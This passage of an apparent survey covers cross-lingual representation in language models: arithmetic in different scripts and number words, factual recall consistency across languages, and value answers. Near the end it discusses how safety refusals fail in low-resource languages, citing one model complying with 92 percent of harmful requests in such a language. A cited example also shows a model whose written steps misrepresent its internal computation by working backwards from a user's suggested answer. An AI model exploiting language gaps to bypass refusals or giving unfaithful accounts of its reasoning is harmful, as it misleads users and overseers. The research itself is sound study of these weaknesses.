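$$S(T) = \frac{1}{1000}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{n=0}^{999} v_n\, e^{-2\pi i n/T} \Big\rVert^2$$

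Here $v_n$ is the vector for the number $n$, and $S(T)$ is the strength of the repetition at period $T$. $S(T)$ had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined. It had the same peaks in word vectors from before LLMs and in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text.

A peak at period 10 suggests that the model represents the last digit, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe can read that digit off the vector. In a construction from the researchers' proof, a number with last digit $r$ and remaining digits $m$ has the one-coordinate vector $Ar + Bm$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.01$, 37 becomes 7.03 and 46 becomes 6.04, so the last digit is obvious. If $A$ and $B$ are both 1, 37 and 46 both become 10, so no probe can tell them apart. The peak remains because the average for each last digit still differs from the others.

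Fu and colleagues found this difference in networks of about 300 million parameters that they trained on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer, the design that LLMs use. The probes scored at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. Similar number patterns in two scripts would therefore not establish that a model can calculate with both.

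The text around numbers also matters. When the researchers replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. A model that rarely sees a script has little surrounding text from which to learn its digits.

### Digits and English number words

Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states of expressions like "5+3" and "five plus three". Exact translations had very similar states, as expected, since "5" and "five" already have similar vectors at the initial lookup. A more informative comparison used 13,293 pairs with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". The states within these pairs were more alike than those within pairs with different values, so the states seem to reflect the result as well as the parts.

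Some of this similarity may arise because the first numbers in the sums are close. The second number in each expression was a single digit, so two sums with the same value must have first numbers within 8 of each other, as in 47 + 5 and 44 + 8. The model's states for two such sums might be similar even if it had not added anything.

The researchers also applied the logit lens to Llama-3 after prefixes such as "8=5+". The digit 3 and the word "three" had similar probabilities until around layer 25, when the digit became more probable. On Chinese text, by contrast, the English word was clearly more probable than the Chinese one from layer 17 to layer 31. These results therefore give little reason to think that Llama-3 converts digits into English words before it calculates.

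In another experiment, Wu's group changed the model's state at the plus sign in equations such as "4=1+3", using the difference between the states for "two" and "three" in English sentences. In more than 90 percent of 846 cases at the best setting, the model wrote 2 instead of 3 and then completed the equation correctly, as "4=1+2+1". This shows that a direction derived from English words can determine which digit the model writes. The group also takes the extra "+1" as a sign that the change affected the model's reasoning, but any model that can add should supply the missing 1 once the text contains the 2.

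### Separate regions for language and arithmetic

Another study seems to point towards separation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained classifiers to tell arithmetic from language using the last token's state. The arithmetic examples were equations like "3*1-2=?" and versions spelled out in English and Chinese. The language examples were ordinary texts in five languages and questions with numerical answers, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. In three models, the classifiers made no errors on new examples at any layer after the initial lookup.

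The classifiers labelled spelled-out equations as arithmetic, even though they consist of words. This is consistent with the model treating a sum as arithmetic however it is written. But classifiers also perfectly separated equations in digits from spelled-out ones. That doesn't show that the two groups of states have little in common, because groups that differ in only one coordinate can still be perfectly separable.

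The classifiers placed school word problems on the language side at every layer, even though solving them requires arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues infer that models use different regions for arithmetic in different formats. The classifiers may instead have learned to recognise bare equations, which word problems don't resemble. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the regions affect what the models can do.

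In a follow-up, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested cause and effect in five models. They compared each problem with an altered version that had a different answer. For each task, they estimated how much each link between components contributed to the right answer and kept the top 2.5 percent as that task's circuit. Then they ran the model on one task with only another task's circuit intact, giving all other links their values from the altered problem.

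The circuits for sums in digits and in English words overlapped relatively strongly and had similar effects across tasks. The circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" differed from the one for calculating it. Circuits for grammar, such as choosing "is" or "are", contributed little to arithmetic. So the circuit depended more on the task than on whether the numbers were in digits or words, at least in English.

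The models were less accurate on sums written in words than in digits, even though the circuits were similar. Llama-3.1-8B solved 96.0 percent of the sums in digits and 85.2 percent in words, while the small Qwen3-1.7B fell from 82.2 to 45.4 percent. The models almost never failed to convert expressions between digits and words, but this doesn't show that they read every number correctly, because the researchers scored only the first token of each answer and a model could succeed by converting the first number alone.

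Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tried to repair such failures. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as bare sums, Python code and English word problems, and identified neurons that mattered in all three formats. Then they took problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but not as a bare sum, and copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

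Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a separate one. However, they copied activity from a successful run on the same numbers, from layer 16 onwards. From about layer 19 on, a probe could usually read the answer from the model's state, so the copied activity may have included the finished answer. If so, the repair shows that the forms share a representation of the answer, but not that they share the calculation.

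### The same sums in Spanish and Italian

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared digits with number words in three languages. They used 2,000 additions and subtractions, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits. The 13 models, of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Before each problem, the models saw one solved example in the same form.

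| Form | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The English score is far below those Kisako and colleagues found, probably because their sums used smaller numbers and they scored only the first token. Long numbers are harder to write in words, since every part has to be right. Italian may be affected most because 44 is one long word, "quarantaquattro", which a tokeniser can split in awkward places.

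To find the circuits, de Varda and colleagues paired each problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 - 22. They used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to estimate how much each MLP unit made the model favour its answer to one version over the other. They used the model's own answers, even when these were wrong, because they wanted to find the units it relies on. They took the top 1 percent of units as the circuit.

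An overlap of 0.145 (the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either) means that about 25 percent of the digit circuit's units also belong to the circuit for English number words. The shares for Spanish and Italian are about 14 and 13 percent. Two random circuits would share about 1 percent, so the models reuse part of the digit circuit for number words, but most of each circuit is different.

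Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian result could be due to chance. The correlation could also arise because better training increases both overlap and accuracy. To avoid this difficulty, the researchers compared different problems within the same model, measuring how strongly the digit circuit contributed to each answer. In most combinations of model and language, it contributed more to correct answers than to wrong ones.

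The measure predicts failure better than success. When the digit circuit contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong, but when it contributed a lot, the answer was right more often and could still be wrong. This is what we would expect if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. A model that doesn't use it for "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós" apparently has no other reliable way to add, while one that does can still misread one of the numbers or add correctly and then miswrite "sesenta y seis". de Varda and colleagues did not determine which of these errors the models made.

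This pattern is hard to explain with fully separate circuits, because a Spanish circuit could produce right answers without the digit circuit. But the results don't show that models turn number words into digits. Circuits found with Italian problems could also predict success on problems in digits, as long as the researchers balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, so the units could belong to a calculation that is no closer to digits than to words.

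The model's uncertainty about its next token often predicted whether an answer was correct better than the circuit did. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty accounted for 11.9 percent of the variation in correctness in English, and the circuit accounted for 11.0 percent. In Spanish, uncertainty accounted for 20.4 percent and the circuit for 5.3 percent. Measuring the circuit is therefore more useful for explaining wrong answers than for predicting them.

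### Twenty other scripts

Changing the script of a number's digits does not change their order or place value. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 expressions, with numbers of up to eight digits, in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts. They focused on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B because smaller models could barely do the task.

The four models could usually read the numbers. They identified the script correctly in 94 to 96 percent of cases. Three of them transcribed about 90 percent of numbers into ordinary digits, and Llama transcribed 77 percent. All four were perfect on Devanagari. They did worst on Osmanya, a script used to write Somali, which several models mistook for Osage, a North American script.

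But when the models had to calculate with the numbers, accuracy fell by about 66 to 87 percent on average. Reddy and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score, but the loss is large either way.

The scoring explains part of the difficulty. A model's response had to match the expected answer exactly, with no other text and in the script of the question. A model that worked out ३६ + ५९ correctly but wrote 95 instead of ९५ got no credit. The researchers recorded correct values in the wrong form separately, but they break down the errors only for a related experiment on punctuation. The drop therefore includes errors in reading, calculating and writing. For Devanagari, reading individual numbers was evidently not the main obstacle.

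### What helps with unfamiliar digits

Telling a model the name of the script made no noticeable difference. Replacing an English operator such as "divided by" with a word from a language that uses the script helped, as did translating the whole prompt. The best prompt was entirely in that language and listed which ordinary digit each symbol stood for.

Reddy and colleagues estimated the size of these effects with a logistic regression. In simplified form, the probability $p$ of a correct answer follows

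$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{script}} + \beta_{\text{prompt}} - 0.198\,k + \dots$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens per digit and the omitted terms cover the operation, the length of the numbers, the model and the problem. Each extra token per digit lowers the odds of a correct answer by 18 percent. Devanagari has a coefficient of -1.995, and the prompt with the digit list has one of +0.581. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving a sum in ordinary digits, switching to Devanagari lowers that to about 35 percent, even with the same number of tokens. The best prompt raises it to about 49 percent. The list therefore helps, but by this estimate most of the gap remains. The regression leaves out Gemini and five scripts on which accuracy was often zero.

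The list helps even though the models could already transcribe the digits well. A model can evidently transcribe ५ as 5 and still fail to use that equivalence when it calculates in one go.

The penalty does not simply follow how common a script is. In samples from four collections of training text, Devanagari made up 9.1 percent of all digits and Khmer 0.7 percent, but their coefficients were almost the same. Chinese had the largest penalty, -3.544, but its numbers included characters for ten, hundred and ten thousand, which makes them closer to number words than to strings of digits.

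Unfamiliar punctuation also lowered accuracy, even with ordinary digits. The models did worst when they had to both read and answer in the format common in continental Europe and Latin America (922.436,38). Some of the drop in accuracy with other scripts may therefore come from unfamiliar notation in general and have little to do with language.

Gemini's results are harder to explain, because its accuracy was consistently low even on ordinary digits with commas. The researchers suspect its tokeniser, which splits numbers into single digits. But Qwen3 4B also splits numbers this way, and with the best prompts it did about as well as the large models. All four large models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may do much better, but there doesn't seem to be a published rerun on them.

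### When two languages come to share their numbers

A model's training text doesn't come with a list of matching digits, so the model has to learn from other evidence that ५ and 5 are the same number. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, studied this problem in a very small transformer. It learned arithmetic modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, in two artificial languages that shared no tokens. Nothing in its training linked a number in one language to the same number in the other.

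When the model learned only addition, it solved nearly all new sums in both languages. The answers in the two languages occupied almost the same few dimensions of its internal states, with an overlap of 0.944 out of 1, compared with 0.216 for separately trained models. When the researchers removed the dimensions that one language used, accuracy in the other collapsed. But the states for the same answer did not match across languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. Reading an answer from one language with the other's output tokens gave the right number 1.1 percent of the time, barely above the 0.9 percent expected by chance.

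The reason is that addition remains true under many ways of relabelling the numbers. Take arithmetic modulo 5 and double everything. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 1, which is also true, because 6 leaves a remainder of 1. In general, we can replace each number $x$ in a sum by $kx + \delta$, and each answer $x$ by $kx + 2\delta$:

$$(ka + \delta) + (kb + \delta) = k(a+b) + 2\delta$$

Modulo 113, there are 112 choices of $k$ and 113 of $\delta$, which makes 12,656 relabellings. The sums alone do not distinguish the correct match between the two languages from the others.

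Choosing the larger of two numbers removes this freedom. The larger of 2 and 3 is 3, but doubling them modulo 5 gives 4 and 1, which reverses their order. When the models learned to choose the larger number as well as to add, the average cosine similarity between matching answers rose to 0.843. Subtraction fixes only zero, because any number minus itself is zero. Models that learned addition and subtraction had a similarity of 0.792 for zero and 0.032 for the other numbers. Learning addition twice under different labels had no such effect, so extra training alone was not responsible.

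The matches also determined what the models could carry over from one language to the other. The researchers trained a classifier in one language to recognise whether an answer was zero, then tested it in the other. After addition and subtraction, this classifier was right 81 percent of the time, but one trained to recognise the answer "one" was right 52 percent of the time, about chance. After addition and choosing the larger number, both were right about 77 percent of the time.

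The three main hypotheses leave out the possibility that languages share machinery but use different states for the same number. Circuit overlap can't rule this out, because two forms can use the same units with different patterns of activity. Similar directions may not rule it out either. After the models had learned to choose the larger number, reading an answer with the other language's tokens still succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time.

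Real text contains many more clues than these toy languages. Prices, dates and page numbers put numbers in order, and ordinary digits appear in most languages' texts. Riemenschneider and Frank expect rare words and languages with little training text to align less reliably because they provide fewer of these clues. The weak results for rare scripts fit that prediction, though nobody has tested whether the shortage of clues causes them.

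### What written reasoning steps change

The models in the tests of scripts and number words had to answer without showing any working. A model that can write out its steps can transcribe ३६ + ५९ as 36 + 59, calculate 95, and then write ९५. All four large models could transcribe Devanagari, so they could probably have used this method. Reddy and colleagues left out step-by-step prompts and tools to isolate the effect of notation, so their results don't show how large the penalty is when a model writes out its reasoning.

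Even in English, models can do much worse when they can't write out their steps. In the follow-up by Kisako and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11.4 percent of school word problems and Qwen3-8B solved 36.8 percent when they had to begin the answer with their first token. Such problems often need several calculations in a row, and written steps let a model use the result of one in the next.

A right answer is also weaker evidence about hidden states when the model writes out its steps. A model that transcribes Devanagari into ordinary digits in those steps can then add using mechanisms that work only on ordinary digits. It would give the same answer in both scripts even if it had no shared representation of the sum.

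Researchers also can't treat the written steps as a record of the internal ones. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that answer showed the same parallel paths as before. In another case, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and the user suggested a final answer. The graph showed Claude working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that would lead to it. But when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it calculated the square root of 64, as its written steps indicated. A solution written in Spanish could likewise follow the model's calculation closely or describe a method the model never used.

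## Facts a model gives in one language and misses in another

Suppose a model stores the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada only once, and asking for the capital in English or Chinese (加拿大的首都在哪里?) leads to the same internal state. Later layers look up the answer from that state, so the lookup succeeds or fails regardless of the language. The model should then recall the fact equally well in every language, unless something goes wrong while it reads the question or writes the answer. If the model instead stored the fact separately for each language, recall would depend on how often the fact appeared in that language's training text.

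### Consistency and accuracy

Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question asked in different languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, use a stricter version that counts only right answers:

$$\text{CO} = \frac{\text{facts right in both languages}}{\text{facts right in at least one of them}}$$

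Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly in English and four in Korean. If all four are among the six, its consistency is 4/6, or 0.67. If only two are, the model answers two questions correctly in both languages and eight in at least one, so its consistency is 2/8, or 0.25. Its accuracy in each language is the same in both cases, but in the second it seems to have learned partly different facts in each language.

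This measure still rises with accuracy. If a model is right 90 percent of the time in each of two languages and its errors are unrelated, it answers 81 percent of questions correctly in both languages and 99 percent in at least one, so it scores 0.81/0.99, or 0.82. At 50 percent accuracy, it scores 0.33. A model that wrongly answers "Toronto" in every language is consistent in the ordinary sense, but that answer doesn't raise its score here.

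Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, separate the two statistically. They sort pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, and calculate how consistent a new method would be if it changed only the sizes of these groups:

$$\sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{same answer} \mid s)\; P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

When a model reasoned through a fixed set of languages and combined the answers, its consistency was 6 points higher than this. Two right answers nearly always agree, and a right answer almost never agrees with a wrong one, so most of the extra consistency must come from cases where the model now makes the same mistake in both languages.

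### How often the answers differ

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) put 783 difficult questions to two mixture-of-experts models from 2025, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ECLeKTic questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of the 12 languages tested. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly in all, some or none of the languages.

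| Questions | Languages | GLM: all / some / none | Qwen3: all / some / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | 12 | 9 / 202 / 172 | 6 / 156 / 221 |
| MultiLoKo | 31 | 0 / 158 / 92 | 0 / 139 / 111 |
| Global MMLU, prehistory | 42 | 0 / 122 / 28 | 0 / 124 / 26 |

GLM answered 62 percent of the questions correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others, and Qwen3 did so for 54 percent. The models answered hardly any questions correctly in every language, but even a model with a 90 percent chance of being right in each of 31 languages would get all 31 right only 4 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

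The researchers estimate that results vary by 1 to 2 percent when they rerun the models or change the prompts slightly, and more in languages with little training text. They also wrote ten English paraphrases of each MultiLoKo question. Across these 11 English versions, GLM's results were mixed for 76 of 250 questions, about half as many as with translations. Qwen3's were mixed for 125, compared with 139 with translations. So for Qwen3, much of the apparent effect of language could be sensitivity to wording. The comparison isn't exact, because there were nearly three times as many translations as paraphrases, so results had more chances to differ across translations.

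Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, compared the answers that four models (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick) gave in six languages. Each model answered each question ten times at each of two sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. GPT-5.1 translated the answers into English. For answer distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, Manev measured the Jensen–Shannon distance

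$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}}$$

This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The average ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. It was 0.13 for questions about capitals and 0.41 for questions about people's occupations.

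Manev attributes the differences to language rather than chance because the pattern was the same at both temperatures. But ten answers is a small sample. If a model gives "actor" six times out of ten in one batch and four times in another, and "singer" otherwise, the distance is already 0.17. Two batches in the same language could easily differ that much when the model is about equally likely to give either answer, so the smaller averages are hard to interpret without a same-language comparison. Many of the questions also have several right answers. The chess player Boris Spassky was a citizen of more than one country, so naming France in one language and Russia in another is not an error.

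### Different answers or just less certain ones

A wrong answer in Hebrew could mean that the model favours a different answer in Hebrew, or that it favours the right one but less strongly. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, describe the difference with a list of scores $z$ for the possible answers and a scale $\alpha$:

$$P = \text{softmax}(\alpha z)$$

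If three possible answers have scores $z$ of 3, 1 and 1, the model gives the highest-scoring answer 79 percent of the time. Halving $\alpha$, which multiplies the scores, lowers this to 58 percent, but the same answer is still the most likely, so a majority vote over many attempts would still find it. If the prompt's language changes $z$ so that a wrong answer scores highest, voting makes that error more likely.

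The researchers sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more answers they averaged, the more similar the results were between the original article's language and other languages. They estimate that a model's most likely answer was the same across languages for about 90 percent of ECLeKTic questions and 95 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions that mixed languages. On this view, changing the language usually makes a model's answers vary more without changing its most likely answer.

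These estimates count agreement whether or not the answer is right, and an average can be right even when most of the answers are wrong. When asked when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years that averaged 1991.7, close to the correct answer of 1992, but with a spread of 8.4 years. A model that represented only the approximate period could produce the same average.

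Voting also helped less than this account predicts in experiments by Diskind and colleagues, which used questions about facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. When the model reasoned in the language of the question, one attempt gave 62.1 percent right answers and a majority vote over 13 attempts gave 61.2 percent. When the model first reasoned about where the fact came from and then reasoned in a language of its choice, one attempt gave 70.4 percent. If scatter had been the main problem, the vote should have helped too. For many of these questions, the model evidently tended to give a wrong answer in one language and a right one in another.

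### Names that don't lead to the shared concept

Recall can fail at the start if the model doesn't connect a name with the concept it has learned facts about. Liu and colleagues tested this with 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 12 models. They asked the models to translate the subject of each fact, such as "France", and its answer, such as "Paris". When a model translated subjects better between two languages, it also tended to recall facts more consistently across them, with correlations above 0.7 in every model.

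They then added the English name to the question, so that a Japanese question about フランス contained "フランス (France)". The table shows the effect for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Recall | Recall with English name | Consistency | Consistency with English name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
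| OLMo-2 13B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The name could help only if the model already had the fact, so some failures must occur as the model goes from the name to the fact. These failures seem to matter most in OLMo-2, whose training text was mostly English. In Gemma, the name recovered only 3 of the 27 missing percentage points. Some of those 27 points will be facts that Gemma gives in no language, but others are probably lost at a later step. Gemma could translate the subject or the answer in at least one direction for over 99 percent of the combinations of a fact and a language pair, but it recalled the fact in both languages for only 64 percent.

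Names had a larger effect on the obscure facts in ECLeKTic. When Piratla and colleagues kept the question in the new language but spelled the names as in the original article's language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy they had lost. The original names came from 12 languages, so the benefit isn't specific to English. However, as with English titles in Korean questions, the original spelling may help just by matching the training text, even if the model had recognised the translated name.

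Models can sometimes answer correctly without a familiar spelling, though. One question, from a Hindi article, was which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. Gemini answered correctly in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

### Facts that only some languages reach

A model could also recognise the name but fail to recall the fact, because only prompts in some languages activate the components that store it. Bandarkar and colleagues looked for such components by comparing languages in which a model answered a question correctly with those in which it failed. They selected experts that the model used more in the languages where it succeeded, excluding the first and last layers and any experts active for many questions. They then switched off these experts, about 20 out of 6,000 per question, and asked again.

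When the experts chosen for a question were switched off, GLM lost 48 percent of its previously right answers and Qwen3 lost 36 percent. Switching off the experts chosen for a different question made each model lose only about 7 percent. So the models rely on the same few experts for a given fact in several languages, which is hard to reconcile with a separate copy for each language. They must also have other ways to retrieve many facts, because more than half of the right answers survived.

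It's less clear that the models miss facts in some languages because they use these experts less. The researchers briefly tried making the models use them more in every language, and this didn't help. They suggest that the experts depend on information that earlier layers had not supplied. In that case, the lower use of these experts results from an earlier failure, perhaps in recognising the name.

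On ECLeKTic, Diskind and colleagues raised models' scores by 6 points by having them reason in the language of the question, by 9 points by having them reason in English, and by 15 points by letting them choose a language after considering the fact's origin. The facts were therefore in the models' parameters, and English was not the best language for retrieving all of them. Here again, though, translating a question also translates its names, so the gain could come from the names or from the change of language. The model answered 51.0 percent of questions correctly when told to reason in the language of the original article, slightly less than the 53.1 percent it achieved when it chose the language itself.

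### Answers that the model finds but doesn't write

The last possibility is that the middle layers contain the answer and the late layers fail to put it into the right language. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found this in two older models, Llama 2 and BLOOM. When they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model wrote 多伦多 ("Toronto"). Some errors occur even later, as when BLOOM placed the Vinson Massif in 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica), two words that start with the same token.

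In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to measure how often this happens in Llama-3.2-3B. In 21.7 percent of the model's errors, the right answer in English became the top readout in the middle layers, but the model didn't write it in the language of the question. In the rest, the English answer never became the top readout. The logit lens can miss an answer that isn't in an English-like form, so the 21.7 percent may be too low. Still, most errors in this small model seem to happen before the final step of putting the answer into the language of the question.

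The researchers also tested whether the model could make the conversion. It gave the right word 56 percent of the time when asked to translate the English answer, but only 21 percent when asked for the fact. They then steered its recall at layer 21 with the average difference between its states in the two tasks. When the English answer was present, this raised the rate of correct conversion from 40 to 68 percent. A second vector, derived from prompts with worked examples, strengthened the earlier recall step. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average. This suggests that the model can often recall a fact and translate the answer, but doesn't combine the two steps without steering.

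### Rejecting false statements

A model doesn't have to write a name when it only judges whether a statement is true. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from the database Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. Five models were given the statements in eight languages, with instructions in English, and judged each one "true" or "false".

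Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88 percent of the true statements in Korean and 85 percent in German. But when a plausible substitute replaced the correct object, it rejected only 30 percent of the false statements in Korean, compared with 58 percent in German. Its results in Japanese were similar to those in Korean. Mistral Nemo had a smaller gap of the same kind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models had no such gap. Gemini may have had an advantage because it had written the statements.

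Llama does worse in Korean partly because it answers "true" to most statements. It accepted 88 percent of the true ones and 70 percent of these false ones, a difference of 18 points. In English, it accepted 80 and 24 percent, a difference of 56. It is much worse at distinguishing true from false in Korean, and this can't be because it fails to write the answer in Korean. Qwen3-8B tended to answer "false" instead, accepting only 40 percent of the true statements in Korean, compared with 61 percent in English. Testing only true or only false statements would therefore give misleading results for both models.

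### Training and steering for consistency

If the facts are already in a model, training might make them available in more languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods on about 59,000 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Before training, OLMo-2 7B answered 47 percent of the test questions correctly in the better-resourced languages, but only 1.7 percent correctly in every one of the 12 languages. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 54 and 5.3 percent.

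No method was best overall. Training on the right answers alone raised OLMo-2's accuracy by about 4 points but hardly changed its consistency. A method called DCO makes a model's preferences among answers more similar across languages. It more than doubled the share of questions that each model got right in all 12 languages, to 6.4 and 11.8 percent, but it did not help Qwen2.5 when the model had to answer without a list of options.

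The researchers' own method rewards a model for each language in which it chooses the right answer, with a bonus if it succeeds in all 12. It improved Qwen2.5's recall without answer options by 9.4 points in languages it had trained on and by 8.2 in others. For OLMo-2, a method that uses the model's English answers as a guide worked better, adding 11.8 points in trained languages and 8.9 in others. The improvement in untrained languages suggests that the training strengthens something the languages share. But after training, nearly nine in ten questions were still answered incorrectly in at least one language.

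Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. A steering vector moved its answers towards those it gave in the other language, but also disturbed answers that needed no change. In one test, a Bulgarian vector made the results worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for only 36. Telling the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the country worked about as well and did much less damage. Manev concludes that inconsistency comes partly from which answer the model selects, not from missing knowledge. This is plausible for facts with several right answers, which the dataset deliberately included, but it doesn't explain why a model would select a wrong answer such as Toronto.

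### Opinions and moral questions

A model's opinions could depend on language more than its facts do, because texts in different languages express different values. In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper tested this with 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Human translators put the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answered each question three times in English and three times in each of the other five languages.

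Most answers were very similar across languages. In every language, the models disagreed strongly that a son's education should come before a daughter's, and told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. What the models refused to discuss varied by language, and so did some of their answers. DeepSeek encouraged a user who wanted to attend a protest when the question was in English, but tried to dissuade the user in Chinese. ChatGPT listed good manners first among the qualities children should learn when it answered in Chinese, and tolerance in English. DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first in Chinese, so culture may not explain ChatGPT's answers. With three answers per question, some of these differences could also be chance.

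Piper mentions earlier studies that found larger effects of language, mostly in older models. One possible reason for the difference is that newer models reason in writing before they answer. Claude reasoned in English in the chat window, whatever the language of the question, and then answered in that language. Similar training on how to respond could also produce similar opinions in every language. The agreement across languages is therefore weak evidence that the models' hidden states represent values independently of language.

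Some answers should differ between languages. One of Manev's test questions is what to do with a dozen empty plastic bottles. In Germany, people usually return them to a supermarket machine for the deposit, while in many other places they put them in the recycling bin. A model that gives the first answer in German and the second in English may represent both customs in every language and use the question's language to infer where the user lives. That inference can be wrong, since a question in Spanish about when to have dinner may come from Mexico rather than Spain.

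Naming the country in the question would test whether the answers differ only because the model links each language to a different place. If they still differ, the model has learned facts about that country that it can't use in some languages. The same test would help with DeepSeek's advice on protests. Warning a reader in Beijing about the risks may be sensible, but someone asking in Chinese about a protest in Paris should get the same advice as someone asking in English. How models should answer questions about values is more disputed. Some researchers regard the models' liberal answers as a Western bias that developers should correct, while Piper argues that a daughter deserves an education as much as a son does, and that a model should give that answer in every language.

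## Whether refusal of harmful requests survives translation

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime, and do most of this training in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

If a model represents meaning independently of language, refusal training in English might be enough to make it refuse harmful requests in any language it understands. A translated request would produce the same middle-layer state as the original, and the later layers would have learned to respond to that state with a refusal. English training could also affect other languages through the small core of parameters that all languages depend on.

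Each step can fail separately. The model may not form the right state, because the translation is poor or the tokeniser has broken the words into fragments. It could then recognise the topic of a request but miss what makes it harmful, much as it can recall a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. Even if the state is right, refusal may depend on something else, such as typical English wording. On English training examples, a rule based on wording would work as well as one based on meaning, so the model need not learn the rule based on meaning. Finally, the late layers have to turn the refusal into an answer, and the model may write a warning and then give the harmful information anyway.

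A shared concept space can even make matters worse. The model has to be able to help before it can do harm:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{able to help}) \times P(\text{no refusal} \mid \text{able to help})$$

Suppose a model can help with 20 percent of harmful requests in some language and refuses none of them. If better training lets it help with 80 percent and it refuses half of those, the share of harmful requests it answers doubles to 40 percent. General training covers far more text, in more languages, than refusal training does. The shared space may therefore let a model understand harmful requests in languages where its refusal training has less effect.

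### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English and 92.0 percent in one of the languages with the least text and fewest tools.

Ivanova also measured how far the model's internal states separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using a clustering score called the silhouette. For each request, let $a$ be the average distance from its state to those of the same kind and $b$ the average distance to those of the other kind. The score is the average of

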